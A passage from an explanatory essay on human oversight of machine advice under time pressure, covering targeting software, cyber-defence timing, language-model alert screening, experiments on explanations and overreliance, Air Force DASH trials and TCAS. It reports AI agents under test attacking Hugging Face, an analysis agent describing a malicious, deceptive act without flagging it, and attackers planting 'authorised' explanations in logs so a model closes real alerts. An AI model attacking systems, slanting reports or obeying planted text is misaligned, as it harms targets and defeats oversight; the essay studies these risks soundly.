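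Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it, and the detection could not show that. Waiting to find out could also have been dangerous because special forces were on the ground nearby.

The other argument for speed applies even when the target stays in place. If software takes over the searching and sorting, people can spend the time they save on the difficult cases. In the earlier example, 20 reviewers have 14,400 minutes a day for 1,000 targets. Without sorting, each target gets 14.4 minutes, which is too short for the difficult ones. If 900 targets are routine and need only five minutes each, the other 100 can have 99 minutes each. That is enough time to pull recent images, read the underlying reports and call the people who wrote them.

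The gain lasts only if commanders don't use the saved time to add more targets. At 5,000 targets a day with the same mix, the routine ones alone need 22,500 minutes, and the reviewers run out of time before they reach any hard cases. In Iran and Gaza, if Feldstein and RUSI are right, the saved time was used for more strikes.

Someone also has to recognise the hard cases. The Minab site would have looked routine because it was fixed and its classification had stood for years in the main database. If planners had sorted targets by how settled each entry appeared, the school would have been among the 900 that got five minutes. Sorting by the age of the newest image examined, or by whether another database held a conflicting note, would have given it a better chance of careful review.

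## Cyber operations: actions faster than a person can read

Cyber defence comes closest to machine speed, though only in the fastest intrusions, since others last for weeks. Detection, spread and blocking can each take seconds or less, so both sides can act before an analyst has finished reading a paragraph. A building on a target list stays where it is during the few minutes someone spends looking for a newer picture of it, but an intruder in a computer network may reach another machine or copy files in that time.

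### How fast intruders move

An intruder often starts on a machine of little value, such as an office laptop, and moves from there to more important ones. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) calls the time between first access and movement to another system "breakout time". It reports that breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 averaged 29 minutes, and that the shortest was 27 seconds. It describes the average as 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one case, the intruders began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

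CrowdStrike sells automated defence software, and one of its executives says in the same announcement that security teams must be faster than their adversaries to win. The announcement doesn't give the number of intrusions or the median. A few very slow intruders could have raised the 29-minute average, in which case the typical intruder took less time.

Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports an even shorter figure, 22 seconds, but this is the median time between one criminal group's break-in and its hand-off to a second group. In 2022 it was more than eight hours. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so there is little left to hand over. The data come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and Google sells security services. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such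 hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025.

Spies tend to be slower. Mandiant reports that the median time an intruder went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-term espionage and North Koreans working undercover in IT jobs. Defenders of a military network have to expect both fast and slow intruders, and the first alert may not show which kind they are facing.

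### One alert from start to finish

Suppose that an analyst watching a military supply network at night receives this (invented) summary:

> Server LOG-7 is probably compromised. A technician's account logged in at 03:12 from an address it has never used, read a file of stored passwords and began scanning nearby machines. No maintenance is scheduled tonight. The recommended action is to isolate LOG-7.

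Isolating a server means cutting its network connections while leaving it running. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, timed the automated part of such work in a simulated network modelled on Google's. The detection software took millionths of a second per event. Two language models took about 0.9 and 6.1 seconds to judge an alert and cite the events behind their verdict. The table uses the slower model's time, and the times for checking, deciding and isolating are assumptions.

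| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Software flags the activity | Under 1 second |
| Language model writes the summary | 6 seconds |
| Analyst reads its 38 words | 10 seconds |
| Analyst opens the login and file records | 60 seconds |
| Analyst phones the technician | 120 seconds |
| Analyst decides and approves | 10 seconds |
| Software isolates the server | 5 seconds |
| Total | About 3.5 minutes |

An intruder who needs the average 29 minutes leaves the analyst plenty of time for this, even if the alert appears 20 minutes after the break-in. The analyst would be too late to stop the 27-second intruder even without checking anything, because reading, approving and the machine's own steps add up to 31 seconds. Isolation without approval would take 11 seconds, or about five if the software didn't wait for the summary.

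These totals assume that the analyst opens the alert immediately. If eight similar alerts are ahead of it in the queue, it waits about 27 minutes, and even the average intruder will have reached another machine before the analyst finishes with it.

### Acting first and checking afterwards

The analyst doesn't have to finish checking before the software isolates LOG-7, because someone can reconnect the server afterward. It could go offline after 11 seconds, while the analyst spends the next three minutes finding out whether the technician was working from a hotel. The rationale still gives the analyst something to check when deciding whether to reverse the isolation.

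Mistakes can then do little harm. If two isolations a day are wrong and each takes ten minutes to undo, individual machines lose a total of 20 minutes of service a day. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. One analyst said, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal." An administrator can unlock it the next day. But a manager they interviewed warned that wrongly isolating a critical server disrupts business.

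Reconnecting a server restores the connection but doesn't undo what happened while it was off. A supply server can probably go without its network for ten minutes at night, but that may be too long for a server that passes aircraft positions to a warship. The Gettysburg's Link 16 network was down on the evening the ship shot down an American jet. The published accounts don't blame cyber defence for that outage, but software that isolated the wrong server could cause a similar one.

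Military cyber commands publish little about which actions their software may take without approval. The closest government guidance is civilian and covers industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and power stations. According to *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology limits automatic containment in these systems to actions that operators have vetted. "Vetted" could mean that an operator approves each action as it comes up, which requires time to read, or that operators put the action on a list beforehand, in which case they have already done the checking.

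The paper's language model can choose only from a fixed list of actions, and separate software enforces this limit even if an attacker has misled the model.

Anyone who wants a person's consent before a server goes offline should build that requirement into the software that carries out the action, because a written instruction to ask for approval is weaker protection. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested models from two providers by having them draft response plans for 200 real incidents at a security centre in the financial sector, then checking whether the plans respected the points where containment or recovery needed approval. Adding the same policy text to the instructions improved one model's compliance and worsened the other's.

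### When waiting is affordable

In offensive operations, the attacker usually chooses when to act. Suppose a military unit has access to an enemy's network and its software recommends wiping a server's disks there. If the server turns out to belong to a hospital, reconnecting it won't bring back the records, and patients may already have suffered.

The unit often has time to check first. Intruders in Mandiant's data went undetected for a median of 14 days. They were other kinds of intruder, so the figure is only a rough guide, but an hour's review would take 0.3% of that time. In an hour, reviewers could find out who owns the server, what else depends on it and whether the damage could spread to other networks. They would also have time to read a rationale several pages long and the evidence behind it.

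Some deadlines in offensive operations are real, because the enemy may repair the flaw that gave the unit its access, or the operation may have to coincide with an air strike. But planners usually know about the air strike in advance and, as with fixed sites in Iran, can examine the target before the night of the attack.

Recovery is also slow compared with the first few minutes of an attack. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (2025) cites an average of 73 days for organisations to respond to and recover from an incident. A language model can propose a plausible but wrong step at any point in that period, but people usually have longer than 27 seconds to question it.

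### How analysts use explanations of alerts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining a machine's recommendation on a security alert. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The text rationales were two or three sentences long.

| Style of explanation | Correct decisions | Average time per alert |
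|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Text rationale | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with optional text | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Participants were fastest with the text, but novices tended to trust it too much. The combined display took 2.4 seconds longer per alert and produced about ten more correct decisions out of 96. If this result holds outside the experiment, the added accuracy justifies the extra time even for an analyst with a minute per alert.

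There are reasons to be cautious about this study. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software. The study had no group that worked without explanations, and it doesn't report accuracy separately for cases where the machine was wrong, which would directly measure overreliance. Participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert and judged it from what was on the screen. They could compare the rationale with the alert's addresses and related events, but they had no time to search the logs as an analyst would.

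Software can also help by finding the evidence and leaving the verdict to the person. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that learns which information is useful for a given kind of alert. It displays evidence for and against each type of attack and makes no recommendation. In a test with 13 people who were not security analysts, accuracy rose by 21.1% and the time per alert fell by 24%. The assistant isn't a language model and the group was small, but the result suggests that software can reduce the work of checking as well as reading.

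Analysts at work seem to use language models in a similar way. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a study of one organisation in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. In the largest group of queries, 31%, analysts asked what a computer command meant. An analyst who asks this already has the raw evidence and wants help reading it. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) notes that the analysts in that study kept the authority to decide.

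The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed were less comfortable with machine judgements. They rated overreliance higher than the other risks on the researchers' list, including invented facts and data leaks, and said time pressure was one cause of it. Many wanted reasons and sources so they could verify the output. One engineer objected that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, so an explanation might make people trust it more.

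A manager expected the checks to disappear gradually. The software would work well, people would skip one review because it was easier, and then they would skip more until the model was making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. A few participants admitted that they already didn't always verify the output. Interviews can't establish how common this is, and people may understate it when talking about their own work.

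### Seventy thousand messages

A person can check one alert in a few minutes, but many AI agents can produce a record that nobody has time to read. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was not a military operation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July.

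If the 70,000 items average 50 words each, they contain 3.5 million words. An average reader would need about 245 hours, or six working weeks, to read them. Someone reading nonstop for the five days would have finished about half. The estimate is probably low, because about 6,000 of the items were files, which may be much longer than 50 words.

Six people on eight-hour shifts, with two reading at any time, could have kept up with the messages. But they would have had no time to check anything, and each would have seen only half of the conversation during their shift. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

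The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 53 hours of reading. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person would need more than 30 working years to read them all.

### When a second machine does the reading

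METR sent two employees and a contractor to OpenAI's premises for six days. They had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading, and spot-checked the results where they could. METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without the agents.

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. At 400 words a page, a thousand pages take 28 hours to read, which is a lot for a six-day visit. The pages were often hard to follow and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators write that they had to defer substantially to the agents.

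Some of the agents' mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The summaries could also be slanted. An analysis agent described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. The investigators had another agent review the account, but it made the account worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the concern.

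The analysts and the subjects were also not fully independent, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that later summarised the record. METR noticed no case in which the model lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out.

A person can test a summary by reading a random sample of the original record. Reading 300 of the 70,000 messages would take about an hour, and the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything that makes up 1% of the messages. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether a summary has left out a common kind of activity, but a poor way to find one crucial order. If only seven messages matter, the sample has about a 3% chance of including any of them.

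Smaller records have the same problem. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* describes a study in which 18 analysts worked with summaries of 50 real incidents. Fully automatic summaries often left out critical details or added errors. Summaries that a person and a model wrote together could save effort and be more readable and consistent.

Screening carries a greater risk than summarising. Analysts who doubt a summary can open the record, but they never see an alert that the software has closed. Canale measured this loss with two Google models that decided which alerts to pass on. Without them, the detection software produced about 33 false alarms a day and found 39 attacks over a day and a half. The stronger model, Gemini 4, cut the false alarms to about three a day but also screened out 12 of the 39 attacks, while the smaller model screened out 17.

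At five minutes per false alarm, Gemini 4 saved the analysts less than four hours over that period. Missing 12 attacks is a large loss for so little time saved, even in a simulation.

Checking the models' citations would not have exposed the mistakes, because both models cited only events in the evidence they received. As with the Patriot battery's classification of the Tornado, a rationale could consist of true statements and still support the wrong conclusion. In a network, the enemy can also write some of the evidence. Canale gave simulated attackers several attempts to insert an innocent explanation, such as a claim that the work was authorised, into records they controlled. This led the smaller model to close 56% of the cases it had not already closed by mistake.

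Canale addresses this by limiting which alerts the model may close. Fixed rules send the most serious ones straight to analysts, and the model can close the rest only when its stated confidence is high. In three simulated runs, the detection software found 127 attacks, and 102 of them reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from about 18 a day to six. In three further runs, it missed four attacks.

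## Experiments on explanations under time pressure

Accident reports can't show whether a rationale would have helped, because nobody can rerun the Tornado's last minute with different text on the screen. Experimenters can come close by giving many people the same advice, making some of it wrong on purpose, and varying the time allowed or the reasons shown. Most of their participants are paid volunteers or students solving puzzles, which limits how much the results show about a missile crew.

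### The alien-medicine puzzle

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023, presented at a conference in March 2024), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked online volunteers to prescribe medicine to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of logical rules. In one example, the alien is thirsty, vomiting and bloated, and has a migraine and brain fog. Under one rule, brain fog leads to low blood pressure. Under another, migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquilizers. Vitamins are also acceptable, but tranquilizers are the best answer because they address more of the symptoms.

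The AI's recommendation appeared in a red box with a one-line explanation, in this case that the alien had low blood pressure. Participants could check the explanation against the rules on the same screen.

The best medicine scored one point, an acceptable but inferior one scored half a point, and a wrong one scored nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its accuracy under this scoring was 70%. Participants had good reason to overrule it in the 40% of cases where it did not recommend the best medicine. Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of those cases in which participants gave the AI's answer anyway.

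Checking the explanation was a poor way to catch an inferior recommendation. If the AI had proposed vitamins because of broken bones, a participant who checked would have found that brain fog does lead to broken bones and that the vitamin rule applies. Every step of the explanation would have been correct, as in the invented rationale for firing on the Tornado. Only a participant who worked through the other medicines would have found a better treatment.

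Time pressure came from two clocks. One counted down the session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then ran into negative numbers, but nothing else happened when the time ran out.

One group of participants had no AI. A second group saw the red box together with the puzzle (*advice first*). A third gave their own answer, then saw the box and could revise (*answer first*). A fourth had a random mixture.

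### What the clock changed

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternately with and without a clock. When the advice came first, overreliance was 51% without the clock and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked with the clock also tended to keep the same pace after it was removed, which confounded the comparison.

In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave each of 316 new participants a single 20-minute session, either with or without clocks. The table does not include the mixed group.

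| | Accuracy, no clock → clock | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Answer first | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points when the advice came first (p = 0.008). Under time pressure, accuracy did not differ significantly between the types of AI assistance.

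Accuracy held up because the AI was right often enough that copying every recommendation would have scored 70%. People without AI did much worse under time pressure. Advice-first help raised accuracy by 11 points without time pressure and by 23 points with it, even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors. This supports giving machine advice to hurried people. But the scoring treats every wrong medicine as equally bad, so a similar average for an air-defence crew couldn't show whether they had missed more missiles or shot down more airliners.

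The volunteers also worked faster than they had to, taking 41 seconds per alien when they saw the advice first, although the recommended time was 60. Giving people time to check doesn't guarantee that they will use it.

Some people copied the AI much more than others, and did so consistently enough that Swaroop and colleagues could predict from the first half of a session who would over-rely in the second. Only those who over-relied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people working without AI. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, over-reliers scored 55% when they saw the AI's advice first and 70% when they gave their own answer first. Personality questionnaires gave only weak evidence of who would over-rely, so an employer would have to identify over-reliers by watching them work.

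The recommendation and its one-line reason always appeared together, so none of these results isolates the effect of the explanation, and the 18-point rise can only be attributed to the two combined. People may have read the reason and found it persuasive, or they may have ignored it and copied the name of the medicine. Swaroop and colleagues leave open whether the recommendation alone would have had the same effect.

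### More time for the same advice

An earlier experiment, *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), tested the effect of time without explanations. In it, 47 online workers predicted whether a student would pass a class, using ten facts such as absences and past failures, along with an AI's prediction of "pass" or "fail". They were told that the AI was 85% accurate, but it was right only 58% of the time in the test.

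In eight of the 36 test cases, the researchers reversed a correct prediction. They chose cases in which the participants' training should have been enough to notice the mistake. Participants rejected 48% of the reversed predictions when they had ten seconds per case and 67% when they had 25 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues explain this as *anchoring*, in which people start from the answer in front of them, adjust away from it, and stop adjusting sooner when they have less time. The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the trend only just excludes zero.

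Participants had to wait out the extra 15 seconds before they could move on, whereas Swaroop's volunteers could answer early and did.

The second experiment, with 479 people, tested whether to spend more time on doubtful cases. This time the participants had three facts that the AI lacked. One group had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and ten when it was high. Another had the same times and also saw the word "low" or "high". The figures below are for cases in which the AI was unsure and wrong:

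| Group | Time for these cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, fixed time | About 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, time set by confidence | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| AI, time set by confidence, with the word displayed | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Extra time alone helped very little. It helped more when people also saw a word explaining why they had it, but when the AI's advice was wrong, they still scored 18 points lower than with no AI. Rastogi and colleagues had no group that saw the word with a fixed time, so they can't separate the effect of the word from that of the extra time. Across all cases, every group scored between 61% and 62%.

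*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports an experiment on advice about uncrewed vehicles. Fuller reasons helped participants use the advice better and reach correct decisions faster, but information about the machine's confidence did not improve accuracy.

### Answering before seeing the advice

The answer-first design in the alien study came from earlier work in which participants had no deadline. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of meals. It also offered substitutes, with estimates of how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste.

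Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately. To encourage the others to think, the researchers had them answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, these three designs, taken together, reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. The share of correct answers rose from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right.

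The added steps reduced the damage from wrong advice but made no significant difference to performance across all the meals. Nearly everyone in the AI groups could see the same explanations, so this experiment also does not measure the effect of the explanations themselves.

Under time pressure in Swaroop's study, answer first again led to less overreliance than advice first, 44% against 59% (p = 0.04). It also took 14 seconds longer per alien, almost a quarter of the minute the battery crew had for the Tornado. It is less certain that answer first protects people from the effect of time pressure itself. Overreliance rose by eight points with answer first and by 18 with advice first, but with groups this size the difference could be due to chance.

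Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had to study a problem before their first answer and how long they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of the time before the first answer depended on the task. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision.

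This looks like the opposite of Rastogi's result, in which more time led people to reject more wrong advice. Both results would make sense if hurried people keep whichever answer they had first. Rastogi's participants started from the machine's answer and needed time to reject it, while Cao's started from their own. If so, operators who are asked for their judgement first would keep it when rushed, rather than defaulting to the machine's answer. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the operator or the machine is more often right.

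Having operators answer first also has a weakness when they and the machine are both wrong. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of AI support in pathology, uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where the machine's mistaken output reinforces a mistaken opinion the person has already formed. An officer who had already decided that Flight 655 was an F-14 would have felt more certain if software had agreed.

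### Reasons with and without a recommendation

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, separated the two things that Swaroop's red box combined. In their simulation, 142 Australian students chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. They had to weigh travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery, and allow for factors such as traffic. Each student completed 120 missions, half of them with a recommendation, and had 60 seconds per mission.

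One group had only the map and the basic figures. A second also saw bars comparing the machine's scores for the two vehicles. A third saw how the machine had calculated the scores, with a symbol above the bar for each factor it had included. If the machine had left out the traffic, the traffic symbol was missing, and a student could notice this by comparing the bars with the map.

Recommendations made the students faster and more accurate at choosing a vehicle, but worse at judging whether the machine's information was correct. The extra information significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when a recommendation came with it. The students seem to have examined the machine's reasons more carefully when they had no recommendation. A designer who wants good decisions on average would display both the information and the recommendation, while one who mainly fears a rare but severe error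 might leave the recommendation out.

Gegoff's students all had 60 seconds. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, used a similar vehicle task but varied the deadline. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the machine's advice, and saw either more or less of its reasoning. Seeing more reasoning improved their accuracy. The shorter deadline reduced it, and more reasoning did not make up for the loss. A person with 12 seconds may therefore decide more accurately when shown more reasoning, but still less accurately than with 25 seconds.

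These displays were graphs and symbols. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) is the nearest test of written reasons from a language model. In it, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than guessing. The workers answered, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answers. The AI was wrong on half of the reviews. One group saw only the verdict, another also saw highlighted words, and a third read an explanation by ChatGPT. ChatGPT received the verdict and wrote reasons for it, as it could have done for the opposite verdict, so the explanations did not record how the AI had decided.

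Even so, the ChatGPT group was significantly more accurate than the other two. This is surprising, because half of those explanations defended a wrong verdict. Perhaps readers found the reasons for wrong verdicts less convincing.

Under time pressure, workers earned their 50-cent bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. In the ChatGPT group, this deadline made people significantly worse both at accepting correct advice and at resisting wrong advice. Written explanations raised accuracy but did not prevent these effects. In Haduong and Smith's statistical model, both explanations and time pressure were associated with less resistance to wrong advice.

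The workers took about 30 seconds per review without a limit, and 20 seconds when the limit was 30. Swaroop's volunteers also used about two thirds of their allotted time. The reviews were 45 to 120 words long, and an average reader needs 30 seconds for the longest ones, so some people must have answered without reading everything, let alone checking it.

Earlier studies that showed people a machine's reasons had mixed results. According to *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, reasons typically help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, but some experiments found no benefit, and in others the reasons made people more inclined to agree with the advice. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of the field, includes some evidence that reasons reduced the time people needed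 to judge a machine's plans for a joint helicopter and drone mission.

### Cadets and officers with four seconds

Few published experiments on time pressure use military personnel. For *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues recruited 36 cadets and officers from Belgium's Royal Military Academy to play drone operators. In each scenario, they had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, given the risk to civilians, allies and infrastructure. They had either four or 15 seconds to decide, and in half of the conditions an AI gave a recommendation first. If they ran out of time, the next scenario began.

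Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of the moral dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues expected people to rely on the AI more when rushed, but the only factor they report as affecting the attack rate is the type of scenario.

Participants did feel less responsible with the AI, averaging 69 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75 without it. They also felt slightly less responsible at four seconds than at 15. Salatino and colleagues take this second drop as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance, but it is weak support because people can feel less responsible for a decision they would have made anyway. Measuring overreliance would require data on how often the AI was wrong and how often participants followed it, and the results include neither.

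The experiment also displayed no reasons, and four seconds would have left little time to read them. An average reader reads 16 words in that time if they don't also look at the scenario.

Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey, in which people inspected X-rays of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. The shorter time hurt performance both with and without a decision aid, and participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Some of the harm attributed to machine advice under time pressure comes from the lack of time itself.

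### The DASH trials

The US Air Force has run larger trials with serving operators, under the name DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, in April 2025, as a two-week event where operators, companies and Air Force programmers built prototype software.

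The second experiment, in summer 2025, was about choosing a weapon for each target. The host squadron's commander told the U.S. Department of War that his unit tests new tools in conditions that "resemble real-world battle management". *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reports that the machines made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without them. BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy*, a summary of the official announcement, adds that two companies' software produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy comparable to people's.

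That is 300 solutions per problem, or one every 0.6 seconds. A team that spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours across all the problems. In practice the software would have to rank the solutions, as Maven ranks targets, and the operators would see only the top few.

The third trial, in September 2025, concerned whole plans, which the military calls courses of action. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable. The machines took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's plans were viable.

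The comparison favors the machines in two ways. First, it sets the best of several systems against typical human performance. Second, Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the scenario combined several services and domains in a way that Air Force training doesn't usually cover. People who had trained for the scenario would presumably have done better than 48%, though they would have been very unlikely to finish in a minute.

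The most useful figure for scrutiny is the time saved. If a machine drafts in one minute what used to take 19, a crew could check the draft for ten minutes and still finish eight minutes early. In ten minutes, an average reader can read 2,380 words, or spend most of the time testing two or three assumptions. The speed and viability figures don't show how well people would use that time, or whether they would catch the three plans in a hundred that would not work.

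### From volunteers to crews

Trained crews probably show the same general pattern. With less time, people judge advice less accurately and stay closer to their first answer. Experienced naval officers in the TADMUS simulator also kept their first assessments when new information contradicted them, and Hawley's Patriot crews had learned to act quickly on the machine's classification. Swaroop and colleagues cite evidence that experts respond to AI advice much as online volunteers do, but add that nobody knows whether this holds under time pressure.

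The size of the effects is unlikely to carry over, and the error rate is one reason. In these experiments, between a quarter and half of the advice was wrong or inferior. No military would knowingly field such a machine. The number of bad recommendations that get through depends on both the machine and the person:

> bad recommendations accepted = recommendations × error rate × overreliance

When 40% of the advice is bad, as in Swaroop's study, a rise in overreliance from 41% to 59% means that people accept 236 bad recommendations out of every thousand they receive, instead of 164. If only 2% were bad, the same rise would mean about 12 instead of 8. But overreliance would probably be higher in that case, because people who rarely see a machine fail have less reason to check it. Salatino and colleagues cite research linking more reliable automation to more overreliance.

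Checking was also unusually easy in the laboratory. The alien's symptoms and rules were all on one screen, while a battery crew had to send a query or radio headquarters. Laboratory explanations were therefore more likely to help than most military ones. But a trained officer may see immediately that a stated reason is absurd, whereas a volunteer has to work it out from rules learned ten minutes earlier.

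*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that people's ability to use displayed reasons may depend on how well they control their attention, which could matter for choosing and training operators. Average results from hundreds of volunteers are a weak guide to how an individual operator will perform.

The research still lacks a comparison of trained crews who have the same deadline and the same advice, with only half of them given reasons for it. Haduong and Smith made this comparison with online workers and hotel reviews, and Tatasciore and Loft made a version of it that compared more detail with less. Researchers can recruit professionals, as van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues did for *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, a study of displayed reasoning in which 34 nautical navigators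 interpreted information from an autonomous collision-avoidance system.

Such an experiment would need about 170 wrong recommendations with reasons and 170 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the acceptance of wrong advice from 59% to 44%. That drop is as large as the gap between Swaroop's two designs under time pressure. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, each condition needs 3,400 decisions. At two minutes per decision, the two conditions together would take about 227 hours, or a little over six hours for each of 36 participants, the number Salatino recruited. The requirement would be somewhat higher in practice because decisions by the same person are not independent.

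An air force that can stage three DASH trials in six months would have the resources for this. Reproducing a real watch would be harder, because an operator may wait weeks before the first decision, while participants who face a new threat every two minutes don't have time to get bored.

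## Whether an explanation can help when there is no time to read it

In the experiments that displayed a machine's reasons, people had at least 12 seconds to decide. A ship's crew facing a missile may have less, and so may an analyst facing a very fast intruder. A sceptic could conclude that explanations are useless at that pace. The argument has three premises:

1. An explanation helps only if the operator checks it before acting.
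2. Checking takes a minimum amount of time.
3. At machine speed, the operator has less time than that.

If all three claims are true, explanations do not help at machine speed. The third is true by the definition of machine speed. This leaves open how often operators work at that tempo and who decided that they should.

In an essay on human control of military AI, Hill and Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, expect that machines in a major war will require decisions faster than people can make them. Officers would clear the backlog by approving recommendations in bundles, deferring to the machine, or changing its settings without permission. One such setting is the amount of information on the screen. A hurried officer might reduce it to save time, and so might remove the rationale. Hill and Gerras think such improvising can at best "maintain an illusion of human control". They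 do not test these predictions.

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by Jacqueline Viteznik of the American policy group ARI, begins with an invented naval officer who has time to read that the machine is 94% confident a boat is hostile, but not to ask what accounts for the other 6%. Viteznik is less pessimistic than Hill and Gerras, because she thinks a minimum delay of five seconds would preserve some judgement. She also writes that the Patriot operator had less than ten seconds in the Tornado shootdown, but the British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute. A minute is long enough to read a short rationale and make a check or two, so the shootdown is a poor example of machine speed.

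### Orders without reasons in the cockpit

Airline pilots work with a machine whose recommendations they follow without checking the reasons. TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates their distance and altitude from the replies. If another aircraft seems likely to come too close, TCAS usually announces "Traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before the two would be closest. Pilots should then look for the other aircraft without changing course. If the danger continues, TCAS gives an order such as "Climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before the closest point. When both aircraft have TCAS, they coordinate their orders so that the crews do not steer into each other.

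Regulators expect pilots to obey a "resolution advisory" from TCAS, the collision avoidance system, despite the term "advisory". The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) advises "an instinctive, immediate reaction". Pilots have five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, and 2.5 seconds if TCAS strengthens or reverses its instruction. Reading one sentence of explanation could take all of that time.

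The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic management, gives the same limits. EUROCONTROL writes that pilots cannot and should not judge in real time whether an order is necessary. The one difference is that the FAA lets a crew disregard an order if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. EUROCONTROL does not, because pilots may be looking at the wrong aircraft. Both put stall and ground-proximity warnings ahead of TCAS.

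Pilots see part of a rationale, since a red square on the traffic display marks the threatening aircraft. But the square's bearing can be wrong by up to 30 degrees, and pilots should not manoeuvre based on the display alone.

Obeying an unexplained order makes sense under this condition:

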